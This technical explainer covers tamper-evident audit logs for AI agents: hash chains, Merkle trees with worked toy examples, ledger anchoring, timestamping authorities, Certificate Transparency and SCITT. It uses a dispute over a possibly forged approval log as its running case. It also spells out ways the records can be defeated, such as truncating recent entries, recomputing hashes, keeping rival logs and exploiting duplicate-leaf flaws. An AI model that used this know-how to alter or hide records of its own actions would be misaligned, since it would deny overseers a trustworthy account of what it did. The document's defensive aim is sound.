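If the supplier has never said when it will anchor, a delayed anchor is weak evidence against it, because it could say that it was saving on fees. Lateness is suspicious only if the supplier has committed to a schedule beforehand, such as one batch every hour, on the ledger within ten minutes. The supplier should anchor an empty batch if nothing happened, because otherwise an outsider couldn't tell a quiet hour from a withheld batch.

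Bindschaedler and colleagues note that checking for strategic delay requires a watcher. This could be a simple program run by the customer or an insurer. The court's expert could also find a late anchor months afterwards, because the ledger keeps the times of its blocks. But a watcher can request an explanation and a copy of the log at 15:10, before the supplier has had long to decide which version to present. Some delays are innocent, since ledgers become congested and connections fail. The watcher can check whether other users' transactions were getting through at the time.

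A supplier that anchors its log on time every hour can still remove the withdrawal before the deadline. Anchoring every minute would leave a person almost no time to do this, but software could still discard withdrawals automatically.

The *Notarized Agents* scheme relies on receipts from outside services, so an agent that contacts none of them leaves no trace. *Notarized Agents* suggests having designated services issue regular "heartbeat" receipts. These might show that the agent was still using its recorded route, but they wouldn't rule out its using others as well.

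### Matching the log against other parties' records

An auditor can look for missing actions by going through the records of the companies that the agent dealt with and checking that each action appears in the log. Starting from log entries and looking for them in the outside records tests only whether the logged actions happened.

Suppose the supplier's agent took 20,000 external actions in a month, and 200 of them, or 1%, are missing from its log. The hosting company, the email provider and the bank together have records of all 20,000. An auditor draws 300 actions at random from those records and looks up each one in the supplier's log. Each has a 99% chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing action.

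If the auditor instead draws the 300 actions from the supplier's own log, the chance of finding a missing action is zero, and drawing 3,000 would not raise it, because every action drawn is already in the log.

Random checks reliably detect only frequent omissions. If 0.1% of actions were missing from the log, a sample of 300 would have a 26% chance of including a missing one, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 to raise that to 95%. If the supplier had deleted only one of the 20,000 actions, a sample of 300 would have a 1.5% chance of including it. When the outside records are available in bulk, software should compare all of them with the log.

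Dai and colleagues did this on a small scale. They compared agents' records with an outside ledger in both directions, using rules they had fixed beforehand, and found 29 of 30 deliberate omissions. Because they controlled the ledger, they also retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls to the model, and every copy matched.

The comparison is much easier if both sides record the same identifier for each action. Otherwise the auditor has to match records by their details, and one log entry for a $50 refund might seem to account for two identical refunds at the bank.

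A mismatch also needs investigating before anyone calls it concealment. In Zhao's hypothetical case, an email gateway shows four messages with attachments sent from an agent's account, but the agent's signed and valid log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, its log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account.

Some events have no reliable outside record. If the agent changes a file on the supplier's own server, the change may leave no trace elsewhere. The customer's message archive might include the employee's withdrawal at 14:02, but the customer would gain from faking that message, so a copy held by an independent email provider would be better evidence.

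If every available log is incomplete, an auditor can try to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. Theodoro adapts a method that statisticians use to count hidden populations. Suppose the logs contain 280 actions, and the final state of the system shows traces of 200 of them, or 71%. The final state also shows traces of 15 actions that are in no log. If unlogged actions leave traces at the same rate, there were about 21 of them, so about 6 appear in neither the logs nor the final state.

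Theodoro tested this on a system whose logging components he repeatedly shut down and restarted. In an average run, 6.8% of actions were missing from every log. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that failed quality checks count as misses. When he used only the logs and not the final state, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs.

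The method depends on the final state revealing logged and unlogged actions at about the same rate. In a separate simulation, actions that left no trace in the final state went missing from the logs 20% more often than other actions. The interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so an auditor would have had no warning. A supplier would cause the same kind of error by removing the events it expects nobody else to have seen.

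## Turning a log into a commitment that exposes changes

After the recorder captures an event, the supplier writes it as a fixed sequence of bytes and links it by hash to the previous event. To get something small enough to publish, the supplier then combines a batch of events under one Merkle root, links that root to the previous batch, and puts the resulting 32 bytes on the ledger. A mistake in these steps can make an unaltered log fail verification or let an altered one pass.

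### Writing an event as bytes

A hash depends on exact bytes, and software can write the same event in many ways. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, one program may write a number as 34 and another as 34.0. Programs also differ in spacing, field order and how they encode accented letters. If the supplier hashes its log with one program and exports it for the expert with another, an untouched log may look altered.

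In *Same Data, Different Bytes*, Gao and Clark (2026) asked AI agents using six models to check copies of datasets against the owner's published hash and then answer a question from the data. When a copy had the same content in a different form, agents with an ordinary hash checker accepted it and answered correctly in 28.5% of trials. The figure rose to 98.8% when the checker first converted the data to a standard form.

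Canonical serialisation is a set of rules for writing data in a standard form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the number format. It doesn't standardise alternative encodings of accented letters, so Gao and Clark add a step that does. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict version of CBOR, a binary format, for their Agent Flight Recorder.

A worse error is to encode two different events as the same bytes, because somebody could then swap one for the other without changing the hash. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026) traces security failures in several blockchain systems to this error and to its converse, in which one object has several encodings.

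Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, found the second error in a tool that records permission decisions for coding agents. The tool's code for OpenAI's Codex joined a command's arguments with spaces before hashing them. A command to delete one file called "old backup" would therefore get the same hash as a command to delete two files called "old" and "backup". Zhou demonstrated this with a harmless printing command on made-up inputs, and did not show that anyone could exploit it in practice. Anchoring such a hash cannot show which command it came from, because the software discarded the difference before hashing.

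### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so if someone edits entry 41, it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 42. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) traces such audit logs back at least to work published by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey in the 1990s.

A chain is an inconvenient way to prove a single entry. To connect entry 41 to a published hash of entry 5,000, the supplier would have to hand over every entry in between, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

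### A small Merkle tree by hand

Suppose an epoch contains four entries: the approval (41), the withdrawal (42), the deletion (43) and a confirmation email (44). For this example only, a hash is a number from 0 to 100. To combine two hashes, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 5, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. The four starting hashes are made up.

| Value | Original log | Entry 42 altered |
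|---|---|---|
| Hash of entry 41 | 17 | 17 |
| Hash of entry 42 | 88 | 25 |
| Hash of entry 43 | 8 | 8 |
| Hash of entry 44 | 63 | 63 |
| 41 and 42 combined | 87 | 75 |
| 43 and 44 combined | 36 | 36 |
| Merkle root (87 and 36, or 75 and 36) | 37 | 1 |
| Epoch root, if the previous one was 20 | 9 | 2 |

The last row links this epoch to the one before. Bindschaedler and colleagues write the epoch root as Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁), where H is the hash function, Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, Rₜ₋₁ is the previous epoch root, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The first epoch uses 32 zero bytes in place of a previous root. Only Rₜ needs to go on the ledger, and it depends on every entry so far.

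To prove that entry 42 was in the log, the supplier gives the expert the entry and two other hashes, 17 and 36. The expert hashes the entry to get 88, combines 17 with 88 to get 87, and combines 87 with 36 to get 37. The expert then combines 37 with the previous epoch root, 20, which is already on the ledger, to get 9. This matches the root the supplier published. The expert does all of this without seeing entries 41, 43 or 44.

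With so few possible values, a cheat could easily find another entry that leads to 9. With SHA-256, such a search is hopeless.

In an epoch of 100 events, pairing likewise reduces the hashes to 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. That takes seven rounds, so an inclusion proof needs seven 32-byte hashes, or 224 bytes. A proof for an epoch of a million events would need only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

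### Two lists with the same root

When a row of a Merkle tree has an odd number of hashes, Bitcoin pairs the last one with a copy of itself. *CVE-2012-2459 (block merkle calculation exploit)* (2012) disclosed that the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same Merkle root. An attacker could repeat the last transaction of a valid Bitcoin block, making an invalid block with the same root. Nodes that saw the invalid version first would reject the valid one. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, developers fixed the flaw and no one is known to have exploited it, but a 2016 release reintroduced a variant, and developers fixed another in 2023.

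The Agent Flight Recorder also duplicates the last leaf, so two different event lists can have the same root. If it duplicates in every odd row, as Bitcoin does, an epoch of 100 events has the same root as a list of 104 in which the last four events appear twice. The 100 events reduce to a row of 25 hashes, each covering four events, so duplicating the last hash has the same effect as repeating the last four events.

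A repeated entry does little harm if the verifier checks more than the root. Each of the recorder's entries contains a sequence number and the hash of the previous entry, so a repeated entry would have the wrong number and the wrong hash for the entry before it. A verifier who checked only inclusion proofs could miss the repetition.

It is safer to pass an unpaired hash up to the next row unchanged. A well-designed tree also adds one prefix byte to entries and a different one to combined hashes before hashing them. Bitcoin's tree lacks these prefixes, so a 64-byte transaction can be mistaken for two joined 32-byte hashes.

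### What the Agent Flight Recorder's tests found

The Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, is a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. Each event has fields for the proposed action, the command, its effects, the policy checks, any human approval, the sources the agent consulted and whoever delegated the task. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

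The recorder stores each event's full content, the payload, separately from a short record containing the payload's hash, the sequence number, the link to the previous record, the tool's name and the time. Only the short records enter the chain and the tree. A ledger program of about 30 lines stores each epoch root along with the epoch number, the account that sent it and the time. The operator declares its account in advance. If that account publishes two roots for one epoch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misconduct.

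The full system took about 48 microseconds per event, about 27 more than plain logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the 48 microseconds as added time, but it is the total. Nearly all of the time per event went to the hash chain, since the CBOR format alone took only 6 microseconds. Closing an epoch took about 30 milliseconds, mostly to prepare and sign the ledger transaction.

The 38 real events they also tested were shell commands, file edits and file reads from five coding tasks. None involved a human approval, the kind of record at issue in the database dispute.

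The tampering test altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. It added the protections one at a time and counted how often the verifier detected tampering.

| Attack | Plain log | With hash chain | With Merkle tree | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
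| Show a rival log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the last event because no later event held its hash. Its detection rate was 90% because it caught changes at nine of the ten positions tested. Testing all 10,000 would have given 99.99%. The miss still matters, since the last event before an agent stops may well be the one in dispute. The Merkle tree caught changes to the last event because the recorder had already saved a hash of every event when it sealed the epoch.

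Rival logs are harder to detect because each is internally consistent. The researchers anchored one log, made a second that began identically but then diverged, and compared the second log's roots with the anchored ones. Every root differed after the logs diverged. Without the anchor, the verifier had nothing to compare the second log with.

### An attacker who recomputes the hashes

The chain's high scores imply that the simulated attacker changed an event without recomputing the later hashes. A real attacker who controls the supplier's machine would recompute them all, as the engineer who removes the withdrawal does. The chain would then be consistent, and its score would fall from 90% to zero.

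The Merkle tree has the same weakness. Its 100% detection rate relies on the hashes saved when the epoch closed, and an attacker with full control can rebuild the tree and replace those hashes too. Detection therefore requires a root stored where the attacker cannot replace it.

Deleting the newest entries is even easier because no hash needs recomputing. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". Zhou tested this on a 600-entry log with an outside copy of the root at entry 400. The tool's own check accepted the log after Zhou cut it to 550 entries, and again after a cut to 350. An auditor with the outside root could detect only the second cut.

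The Agent Flight Recorder's anchoring has the same limit. Its tampering test used 10,000 events in epochs of 100, so every event belonged to a sealed epoch. A live log would usually have between 1 and 99 events waiting for the next seal. At one event per second, an attacker could rewrite up to about 100 seconds of recent history, and more if the ledger were slow. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deletions from the end of the log after a break-in requires copies held elsewhere.

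A secret key can help against an attacker who has access to the log but not the key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) mixed a key into every hash and detected all 500 tampering attempts, including forged links. But in the database dispute, the suspected forger is the supplier, who has the key. The expert would also need the key to check the log, and could then forge entries too.

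The outside evidence can be as small as the number of records and the latest hash, held by somebody the operator does not control, as in the open-source agent recorder described in a news article (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*). It could be kept on a public ledger or in the customer's inbox. In the rival-log test, a root emailed to the customer beforehand would have exposed the second log just as well.

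Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare a blockchain with a conventional alternative, such as roots signed by a time-stamping authority (TSA), so their results do not show that a blockchain detects more tampering. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) sealed agent records with a signature, a TSA timestamp and a Merkle log, without a blockchain. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering tested, but these tests differed from those of Bindschaedler and colleagues.

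### Two draft record formats

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) are proposed formats for agent logs and, like Emirdag's draft, individual submissions to the IETF. Both use SHA-256 hash chains, but they protect very different amounts of information.

| | Agent Audit Trail | AIVS |
|---|---|---|
| Serialisation | JCS | JSON with sorted fields and no spaces |
| What each link protects | The whole previous record | Row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous hash |
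| Inputs and outputs | Hashes in the record, inside the chain | Readable text, outside the chain |
| Signature | Optional, on each record | Optional, on one hash for the session |
| Outside timestamp | Optional, from a TSA | Not included |

The third row matters most. Suppose a supplier's AIVS log shows a deletion command aimed at the live database. The supplier could later change the text to name a test copy, and the chain and signature would still pass, because neither covers the command's inputs. Stone left them out deliberately so that operators could shorten outputs and hide passwords without breaking the chain. But an operator could do both and still protect the text by hashing the shortened, redacted version.

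AIVS also recommends storing any JavaScript that an agent runs, together with the code's hash, and says this provides "cryptographic proof of exactly what code ran". But the code and its hash are both in the unprotected inputs, so somebody could replace them.

Stone did correct another flaw in April 2026. AIVS had joined fields with colons before hashing, so an action type of "tool" with the tool name "call:eval" produced the same text as "tool:call" with "eval". The draft now uses JSON, which keeps the fields apart, but it has no rule for writing numbers. Python writes a time that falls on a whole second with ".0" at the end and JavaScript doesn't, so programs in the two languages could compute different hashes for the same row.

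For agents that visit many web pages, AIVS offers an optional Merkle tree that duplicates any unpaired leaf. Its leaves are hashes of page content without sequence numbers. Three pages therefore give the same root as those three pages with the last one repeated, and no chain of page records exposes the difference.

Agent Audit Trail protects the content better. If the supplier changed the hash of the deletion command's parameters, the next record's link would no longer match. But the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so the expert would have to get the command itself from a separate store.

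The draft ends each session with a closing record that contains one hash of all the earlier links. The operator can anchor this hash or send it to a timestamping authority. The hash doesn't cover the closing record itself, so the record count and duration stated there are unprotected. The operator could fix this by anchoring a hash of the closing record instead.

When asked to erase personal data, the operator replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's hash, time and identifier. The next record still links to the original hash, so the verifier knows that a record existed. But the verifier can no longer check the time on the tombstone, because that would require rehashing the original. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this problem by chaining hashes of the content and storing the content separately. The operator can then erase the content, and the verifier can still check the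 record and its links.

### What the expert still needs

The ledger gives the expert a root, a time and an account. To check the approval under the Agent Flight Recorder's scheme, the expert also needs the approval's record, the seven hashes of its inclusion proof, the encrypted payload and its decryption key. The expert decrypts the payload, checks it against the hash in the record, and follows the proof up to the root. A wrong key or a substituted payload would fail this check.

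The supplier derives a separate key for each payload from the epoch key, so it can disclose the approval without opening the other 99 events. If a court orders it to hand over the epoch key, all 100 events become readable. Deleting one event's key does not erase that event, because the supplier can derive the key again from the epoch key.

The expert must also compare any summary or receipt with the record it describes. Zhou created validly signed receipts that differed from the log in the decision, the tool, the reason, the rule applied or the time. The verifier initially accepted all five because it checked the signature but not whether those details matched the log.

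If the supplier loses the payload and nobody else has a copy, the anchor shows only that the supplier had committed to some record by the time of the anchor. The expert can't tell whether the loss was accidental or deliberate. Incomplete logs are a problem in practice. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the logs of the agent that attacked it in July 2026.

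The supplier can reduce this risk by sending the customer an encrypted copy of each payload when it anchors the epoch, and leaving the decryption keys with a third party. The contract could also state that if the supplier fails to produce an anchored record, the court may assume the record would have helped the customer.

### Hashes of guessable data

A hash hides data only if nobody can guess the data. If a log contains the hash of a decision that must be either "approved" or "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The same method works on the hash of a payment amount under $1 million, because there are only 100 million possible amounts in whole cents and an ordinary laptop can hash them all within minutes.

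Anyone who guesses the data behind a hash can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. Agent Audit Trail says one of its hashes "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is true of the hash function but doesn't prevent guessing. In the draft's sample payment, the hash of the parameters begins d4735e3a, which is the hash of the text "2", and the hash of the agent's reasoning begins 6b86b273, which is the hash of "1". These are obviously placeholders, but anyone who has seen the two hashes before can immediately recognize the original text.

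Publishing only the root of a large epoch gives the public little to test guesses against. People who receive records and proofs can often test guesses about a neighbouring event, perhaps another customer's, because its hash is usually the first one in an inclusion proof. If the supplier anchors the bare hash of a single approval, anyone can test guesses against it indefinitely.

Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents an outsider from finding the data by hashing guesses. If 32 random bytes precede "approved", the outsider would have to guess those bytes too, which is impossible in practice. The supplier stores the random value with the payload and gives both to the expert, who includes the value when recomputing the hash. Each item needs its own random value so that disclosing one does not expose the others.

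The random value also has to stay secret. Agent Audit Trail has an optional random field for detecting repeated records, but anyone who has the record can read the field, and the draft doesn't mix it into the hashes of inputs or parameters. A tombstone may keep an unprotected hash of the erased content, so someone who guesses the content correctly could still confirm it. If the original hash had included a secret random value, the operator could prevent this by deleting that value along with the content.

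## Timestamping and transparency logs without a blockchain

At 15:00 the supplier in the database dispute has a 32-byte root and needs someone outside the company to vouch for when it existed. Cryptographers developed several ways to do this in the early 1990s, long before Bitcoin.

### Linking each timestamp to the last

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a service that keeps a copy of every document and the date it arrived. Such a service could read its clients' secrets, would need a lot of storage, and might lose or damage a copy. Clients can avoid the first two problems by sending only a hash. If the service signs the hash together with the date and returns the result, it doesn't need to keep any records.

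A dishonest service could still collude with a client and sign a stamp tomorrow that bears today's date.

Haber and Stornetta's first solution is to put part of each client's request into the next client's certificate. Certificate number n is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ)

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client, yₙ is the hash the client sent, and Lₙ is the link to the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

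The service signs the certificate. When the next request comes in, the service also tells the client who made it.

Suppose the supplier's 15:00 root was request 500 and a law firm made request 501. The law firm's certificate contains the supplier's hash. If the supplier and the service substitute a different log the next morning, they can produce a new certificate 500, but the law firm still has the old hash. The expert can ask the law firm for its certificate, then ask client 502, and so on until satisfied. The service can't postdate a certificate either, because it would have to contain hashes from requests the service hasn't received yet.

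The only option left to the conspirators is to fake a chain of certificates, using cooperative or invented clients, that is longer than the expert is willing to check. The method also relies on clients keeping their certificates. In a second version, each certificate links to the previous k requests instead of just one, so the expert can ask any of the next k clients.

Haber and Stornetta's other solution needs no central service. The document's hash selects k people from a public directory, so the client can't choose its friends as witnesses. Each person selected signs the hash and the time. If a fraction α of the people in the directory would sign a false time, a cheat has to try about α⁻ᵏ different hashes before one selects only dishonest people. With 20 signatures and 10% of people dishonest, that is 10²⁰ attempts. With 90% dishonest, it is about eight, and raising it to 10²⁰ would take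 around 440 signatures. Haber and Stornetta add that a cheat would also have to find a plausible document for each hash, but this is easy with an AI log, because changing a random value in one record gives the log a new hash without changing what it records about the agent.

Both solutions establish when a document was stamped, which may be well after it was written. Haber and Stornetta therefore advise treating a timestamp only as evidence that a document "has not been back-dated". They make an exception when stamping is part of creating the record. Their example is a telephone switch that can't process a call without linking information from the previous one. A tool gateway could similarly block the agent's deletion command until it receives a timestamp for the approval.

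They also suggest that a company could list the hashes of each day's documents in a log and timestamp only the log, much like committing an epoch. They expect this to work best for documents that nobody has a reason to falsify until much later. An approval for a database that has just disappeared doesn't fit that description, because someone may have a reason to falsify it immediately.

### A hash in the newspaper

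Checking a chain of N certificates can take N steps. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes shortening this by combining requests in a Merkle tree, so that each client keeps only about log₂N hashes. The tree's root represents everyone's requests and is small enough to publicise. The paper suggests printing it every day in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would preserve the newspaper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places.

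Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with Surety's then-current hash, printed in the New York Times. In a talk covered by NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*, one of the inventors explained that every bit of the printed hash depends on every request Surety has received since it began.

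If a summary covering the supplier's root appears in Wednesday's newspaper, the expert can be confident that the root existed before the newspaper went to press, even if everyone at the timestamping company is dishonest. But the newspaper can't show whether the root dates from 15:00 or 22:00 on Tuesday. To establish that, the expert needs the service's clock or the certificates of neighbouring clients. Bayer and colleagues point out that anyone who wants more precise times can record the intermediate roots as the service broadcasts them. The customer could do this automatically every hour.

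A service that printed the wrong hash would soon be caught, because its clients' proofs would no longer lead to the printed value. This check would not expose a client that submitted two conflicting logs, because the service would include both hashes in the tree and both would have valid proofs.

### What a time-stamping authority signs

An ordinary time-stamping authority (TSA) uses neither links nor newspapers. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), usually called RFC 3161, defines the standard way to request and issue a timestamp. The client sends a hash and the name of the hash function. It can also send a nonce, a large random number used only once, and ask the TSA to follow a particular policy. The TSA replies with a signed token. The supplier's token might contain the following.

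| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Hash and hash function | The 15:00 root, made with SHA-256 |
| Time | 15:00:02 |
| Accuracy (optional) | 1 second |
| Serial number | A number that this TSA has given to no other token |
| Policy | A code for the rules under which the TSA issued the token |
| Nonce | The random number the supplier sent |

The TSA signs tokens with a key that it uses for nothing else. It must not examine the hash except to check that its length is right for the hash function, and it must not name the client in the token. A token therefore gives the expert a time for the log but does not identify who requested the token.

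When the token arrives, the supplier checks the signature, the TSA's certificate and the hash. It also compares the token's time with its own clock or checks that the nonce matches, to rule out an old token. Months later, the expert hashes the log again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the signature and certificate. The expert doesn't need to contact the TSA, which might have closed by then.

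The accuracy field gives a margin on either side of the stated time. In the example, the TSA created the token between 15:00:01 and 15:00:03. Unless the TSA guarantees that its tokens are in order, a verifier can order two tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their margins. If an agent received an approval and acted on it 1.5 seconds later, tokens accurate to one second could not show which came first. Adams and colleagues set no minimum accuracy, and a TSA that leaves the field out may state its accuracy in its policy instead. Almost any working clock is accurate enough to order the approval and the deletion, which were two minutes apart, but many agents take several actions in a second.

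A dishonest TSA, or a thief with its key, could sign a token at 09:00 and date it 15:00 the previous day. The supplier's checks protect an honest supplier against a TSA with a bad clock, but a supplier that had asked for the false time would have no reason to reject it. The expert couldn't tell the token from a genuine one. Even its serial number need not look out of place, because serial numbers must be unique but don't have to be consecutive. The fraud leaves no evidence unless the TSA keeps a list of its tokens that it can't secretly rewrite.

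A TSA has much less power over the log itself. It receives only a hash, so it can't read the records, and if it signed a different hash the supplier would notice at once.

### Two independent authorities

The supplier can send the same root to two TSAs, which makes a false date harder to obtain. Adams and colleagues briefly suggest this as protection against a stolen key, but it also helps against a corrupt TSA, because the supplier would need both TSAs to give the false date.

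This works only if the verifier requires both tokens. If either one is enough, a second TSA makes fraud easier, because the supplier needs only one of the two to cooperate. The contract should also name both TSAs in advance, so that the supplier can't look for a corrupt pair after a dispute starts.

Suppose one token is stamped 15:00 and the other 18:00. If the expert believes that at least one TSA is honest but doesn't know which, they can safely conclude that the log existed by 18:00. With three TSAs, of which at most one is dishonest, the expert can rely on the second-earliest time, because at least one of the two earliest tokens must come from an honest TSA. A third TSA also lets the supplier continue timestamping if one is out of service.

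The TSAs should be independent in practice, since two brands might belong to the same company or take their time from the same faulty source. Extra TSAs also do not help against rival versions of the log, because the supplier can get a full set of tokens for each version, and TSAs normally have no public list where the customer could find the other set.

### Certificate Transparency

A transparency log provides such a list. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and an authority that makes a mistake or suffers a break-in can give an impostor a valid certificate for somebody else's site. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar obtained valid certificates for Google's sites. Google could not look up who had issued certificates in its name, because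 there was no complete public list.

Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit certificates to public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of submission. The evidence is usually a signed promise from the log to add the certificate within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours. Anyone who has the promise and can show that the certificate is missing after that time can prove that the log broke its promise.

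Each log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It periodically signs a tree head, which contains the number of entries, the root and a timestamp. An inclusion proof, like the one for the withdrawal in the previous section, shows that an entry is in the tree. A consistency proof shows that a larger tree contains all the entries of an earlier one in the same order.

The toy tree from the previous section can illustrate a consistency proof. The entries' hashes were 17, 88, 8 and 63, and two hashes a and b combined to give the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 101. Suppose the log had only three entries when the customer last looked. The first two combine to give 87. The third has no partner, so it moves up unchanged, and combining 87 with 8 gives a root of 99. The customer saves this number. After the fourth entry arrives, the root is 37.

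To prove it has only added an entry, the log sends the customer 87, 8 and 63. The customer combines 87 with 8 to get 99, the old root. The customer then combines 8 with 63 to get 36, and 87 with 36 to get 37, the new root. Both calculations use the same 87 and 8, so the first three entries are still there.

If the log had since altered the second entry, as in the earlier table, the new tree would contain 75 instead of 87, and its root would be 1. Sending 87 would reproduce only the old root, and sending 75 only the new one. With a real hash function, the log cannot construct a proof that matches both. Even for a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs only about 20 hashes.

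Consistency also limits backdating. A log operator who accepts a record on Wednesday can't insert it among Tuesday's entries without making the consistency proof fail. The operator could put a false time on the record, but it would still come after everything readers had already seen.

### Different histories for different readers

A dishonest transparency-log operator can pass all these checks by keeping two trees. The operator could show the customer a tree containing the supplier's root for a log that includes the withdrawal, and show the court a tree containing a conflicting root instead. Each tree is append-only, so both readers receive valid inclusion and consistency proofs indefinitely.

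The customer and the court can detect the discrepancy by comparing their tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the log's operator signed two different versions of the log, and anyone can check the signatures. But the customer and the court have to make the comparison, and the first Certificate Transparency standard did not specify how.

Witnesses routinely check that a log's tree heads are consistent with each other. Each witness stores the size and root of the last tree head it signed. When the log presents a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and countersigns only if the proof is valid, so an honest witness never signs tree heads from two conflicting trees. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it, and they can check the signatures without contacting anyone.

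The number of signatures readers require determines how many dishonest witnesses it takes to get two conflicting trees accepted. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. If one witness is dishonest, the log can show one tree to two of the honest witnesses and another to the other two. The dishonest witness signs both, so each tree has three signatures. If readers require four signatures, this takes three dishonest witnesses. In general, with n witnesses of which f are dishonest, two conflicting trees can't both get t signatures if 2t is greater than n + f. However, requiring four out of five signatures means the log stalls if two witnesses are offline.

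Witnesses don't need to read the entries. Monitors do that, downloading the whole log and looking for anything suspicious. A website's owner might use a monitor to look for certificates they never requested. The customer in the database case could watch for a second root from the supplier covering the same hour.

### A log that failed because of one bit

Monitors have caught failures. At the end of June 2021, Andrew Ayer, who runs the certificate monitoring service Cert Spotter, found that the entries in a log called Yeti 2022 did not produce the root that the log had signed. The log belonged to DigiCert, a large certificate authority. Ayer reported the mismatch on Certificate Transparency's public mailing list. One bit in the stored hash of one entry had flipped, probably because of a hardware fault.

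DigiCert could not repair the log. No certificate matched the damaged hash, and correcting the hash would have changed a root that the log had already signed. DigiCert had to stop using the log for new certificates.

The check that detected this fault would also have detected a deliberate change to the entry, but the mismatch alone would not have shown which had happened. Finding the mismatch required someone to download the entries and recompute the root, because an inclusion proof for another certificate would not have revealed it.

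### SCITT and signed statements

Certificate Transparency handles only certificates. SCITT, the architecture behind Emirdag's draft for agent records, extends the idea to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote the standard, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, mainly for software supply chains, where a statement might be a list of a program's components or the result of a security scan.

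The organisation making a statement, called the issuer, signs it along with its own name and the name of the subject. The supplier might sign the root of its agent log for 14:00 to 15:00. If the content is large or confidential, the issuer can sign a hash of it. It then sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which does the following:

1. It checks that the sender may submit statements.
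2. It verifies the issuer's signature and the required fields.
3. It applies its registration policy, a set of published rules for what it accepts.
4. It adds the statement to its log.
5. It returns a signed receipt containing an inclusion proof.

The service must also log its registration policy, so an auditor can later check whether it followed the rules in force at the time. A receipt always comes after registration, unlike the promise in Certificate Transparency. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a receipt for the last entry in a log of eight needs three hashes. The expert can verify such a receipt offline.

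According to their security section, an issuer can make false statements, by mistake or on purpose, and registering one "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Other parties can register statements that contradict the supplier's, and the reader has to decide whom to believe.

Readers also can't assume that issuers signed statements in the order in which they appear in the log, unless the registration policy promises this. If the supplier registered each event separately and the approval appeared after the withdrawal, a court might think that the employee had changed their mind twice, when the supplier may only have submitted the statements in that order.

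Issuers can also register some statements and hold back others. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. This stops a supplier from relying on an unregistered statement, but it does not reveal an unfavourable statement that the supplier never shows anyone.

SCITT could help expose rival logs if the supplier always uses the same issuer name and a fixed subject name for each hour. The customer could then search the service's log for every statement about that hour. But the issuer chooses the subject name, so a dishonest supplier could register a second root under a slightly different name. The supplier and customer therefore need to agree on the service and the names in advance.

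Birkholz and colleagues require the service to keep a single history. Its receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional. The architecture leaves the choice of log design and its detailed security to other documents. A customer who wants protection against two histories should therefore choose a service that offers consistency proofs and has independent witnesses.

The table below shows whom the expert has to trust under each arrangement. In every case, the supplier is still responsible for the content of its log.

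| Method | Who must be trusted, and for what | Evidence if they cheat |
|---|---|---|
| One TSA | The TSA, for the time | None in the token |
| Two TSAs, both required | At least one of them, for the time | None if both collude |
| Linked timestamps with a printed hash | The newspaper and libraries, for the date; the service or other clients, for the hour | Other clients' certificates, or a proof that doesn't lead to the printed hash |
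| Transparency log without witnesses | The log's operator, to show everyone the same tree | Two conflicting signed tree heads, if readers compare them |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses, to refuse a second tree | A tree head without enough signatures, or conflicting ones that the same witness signed |
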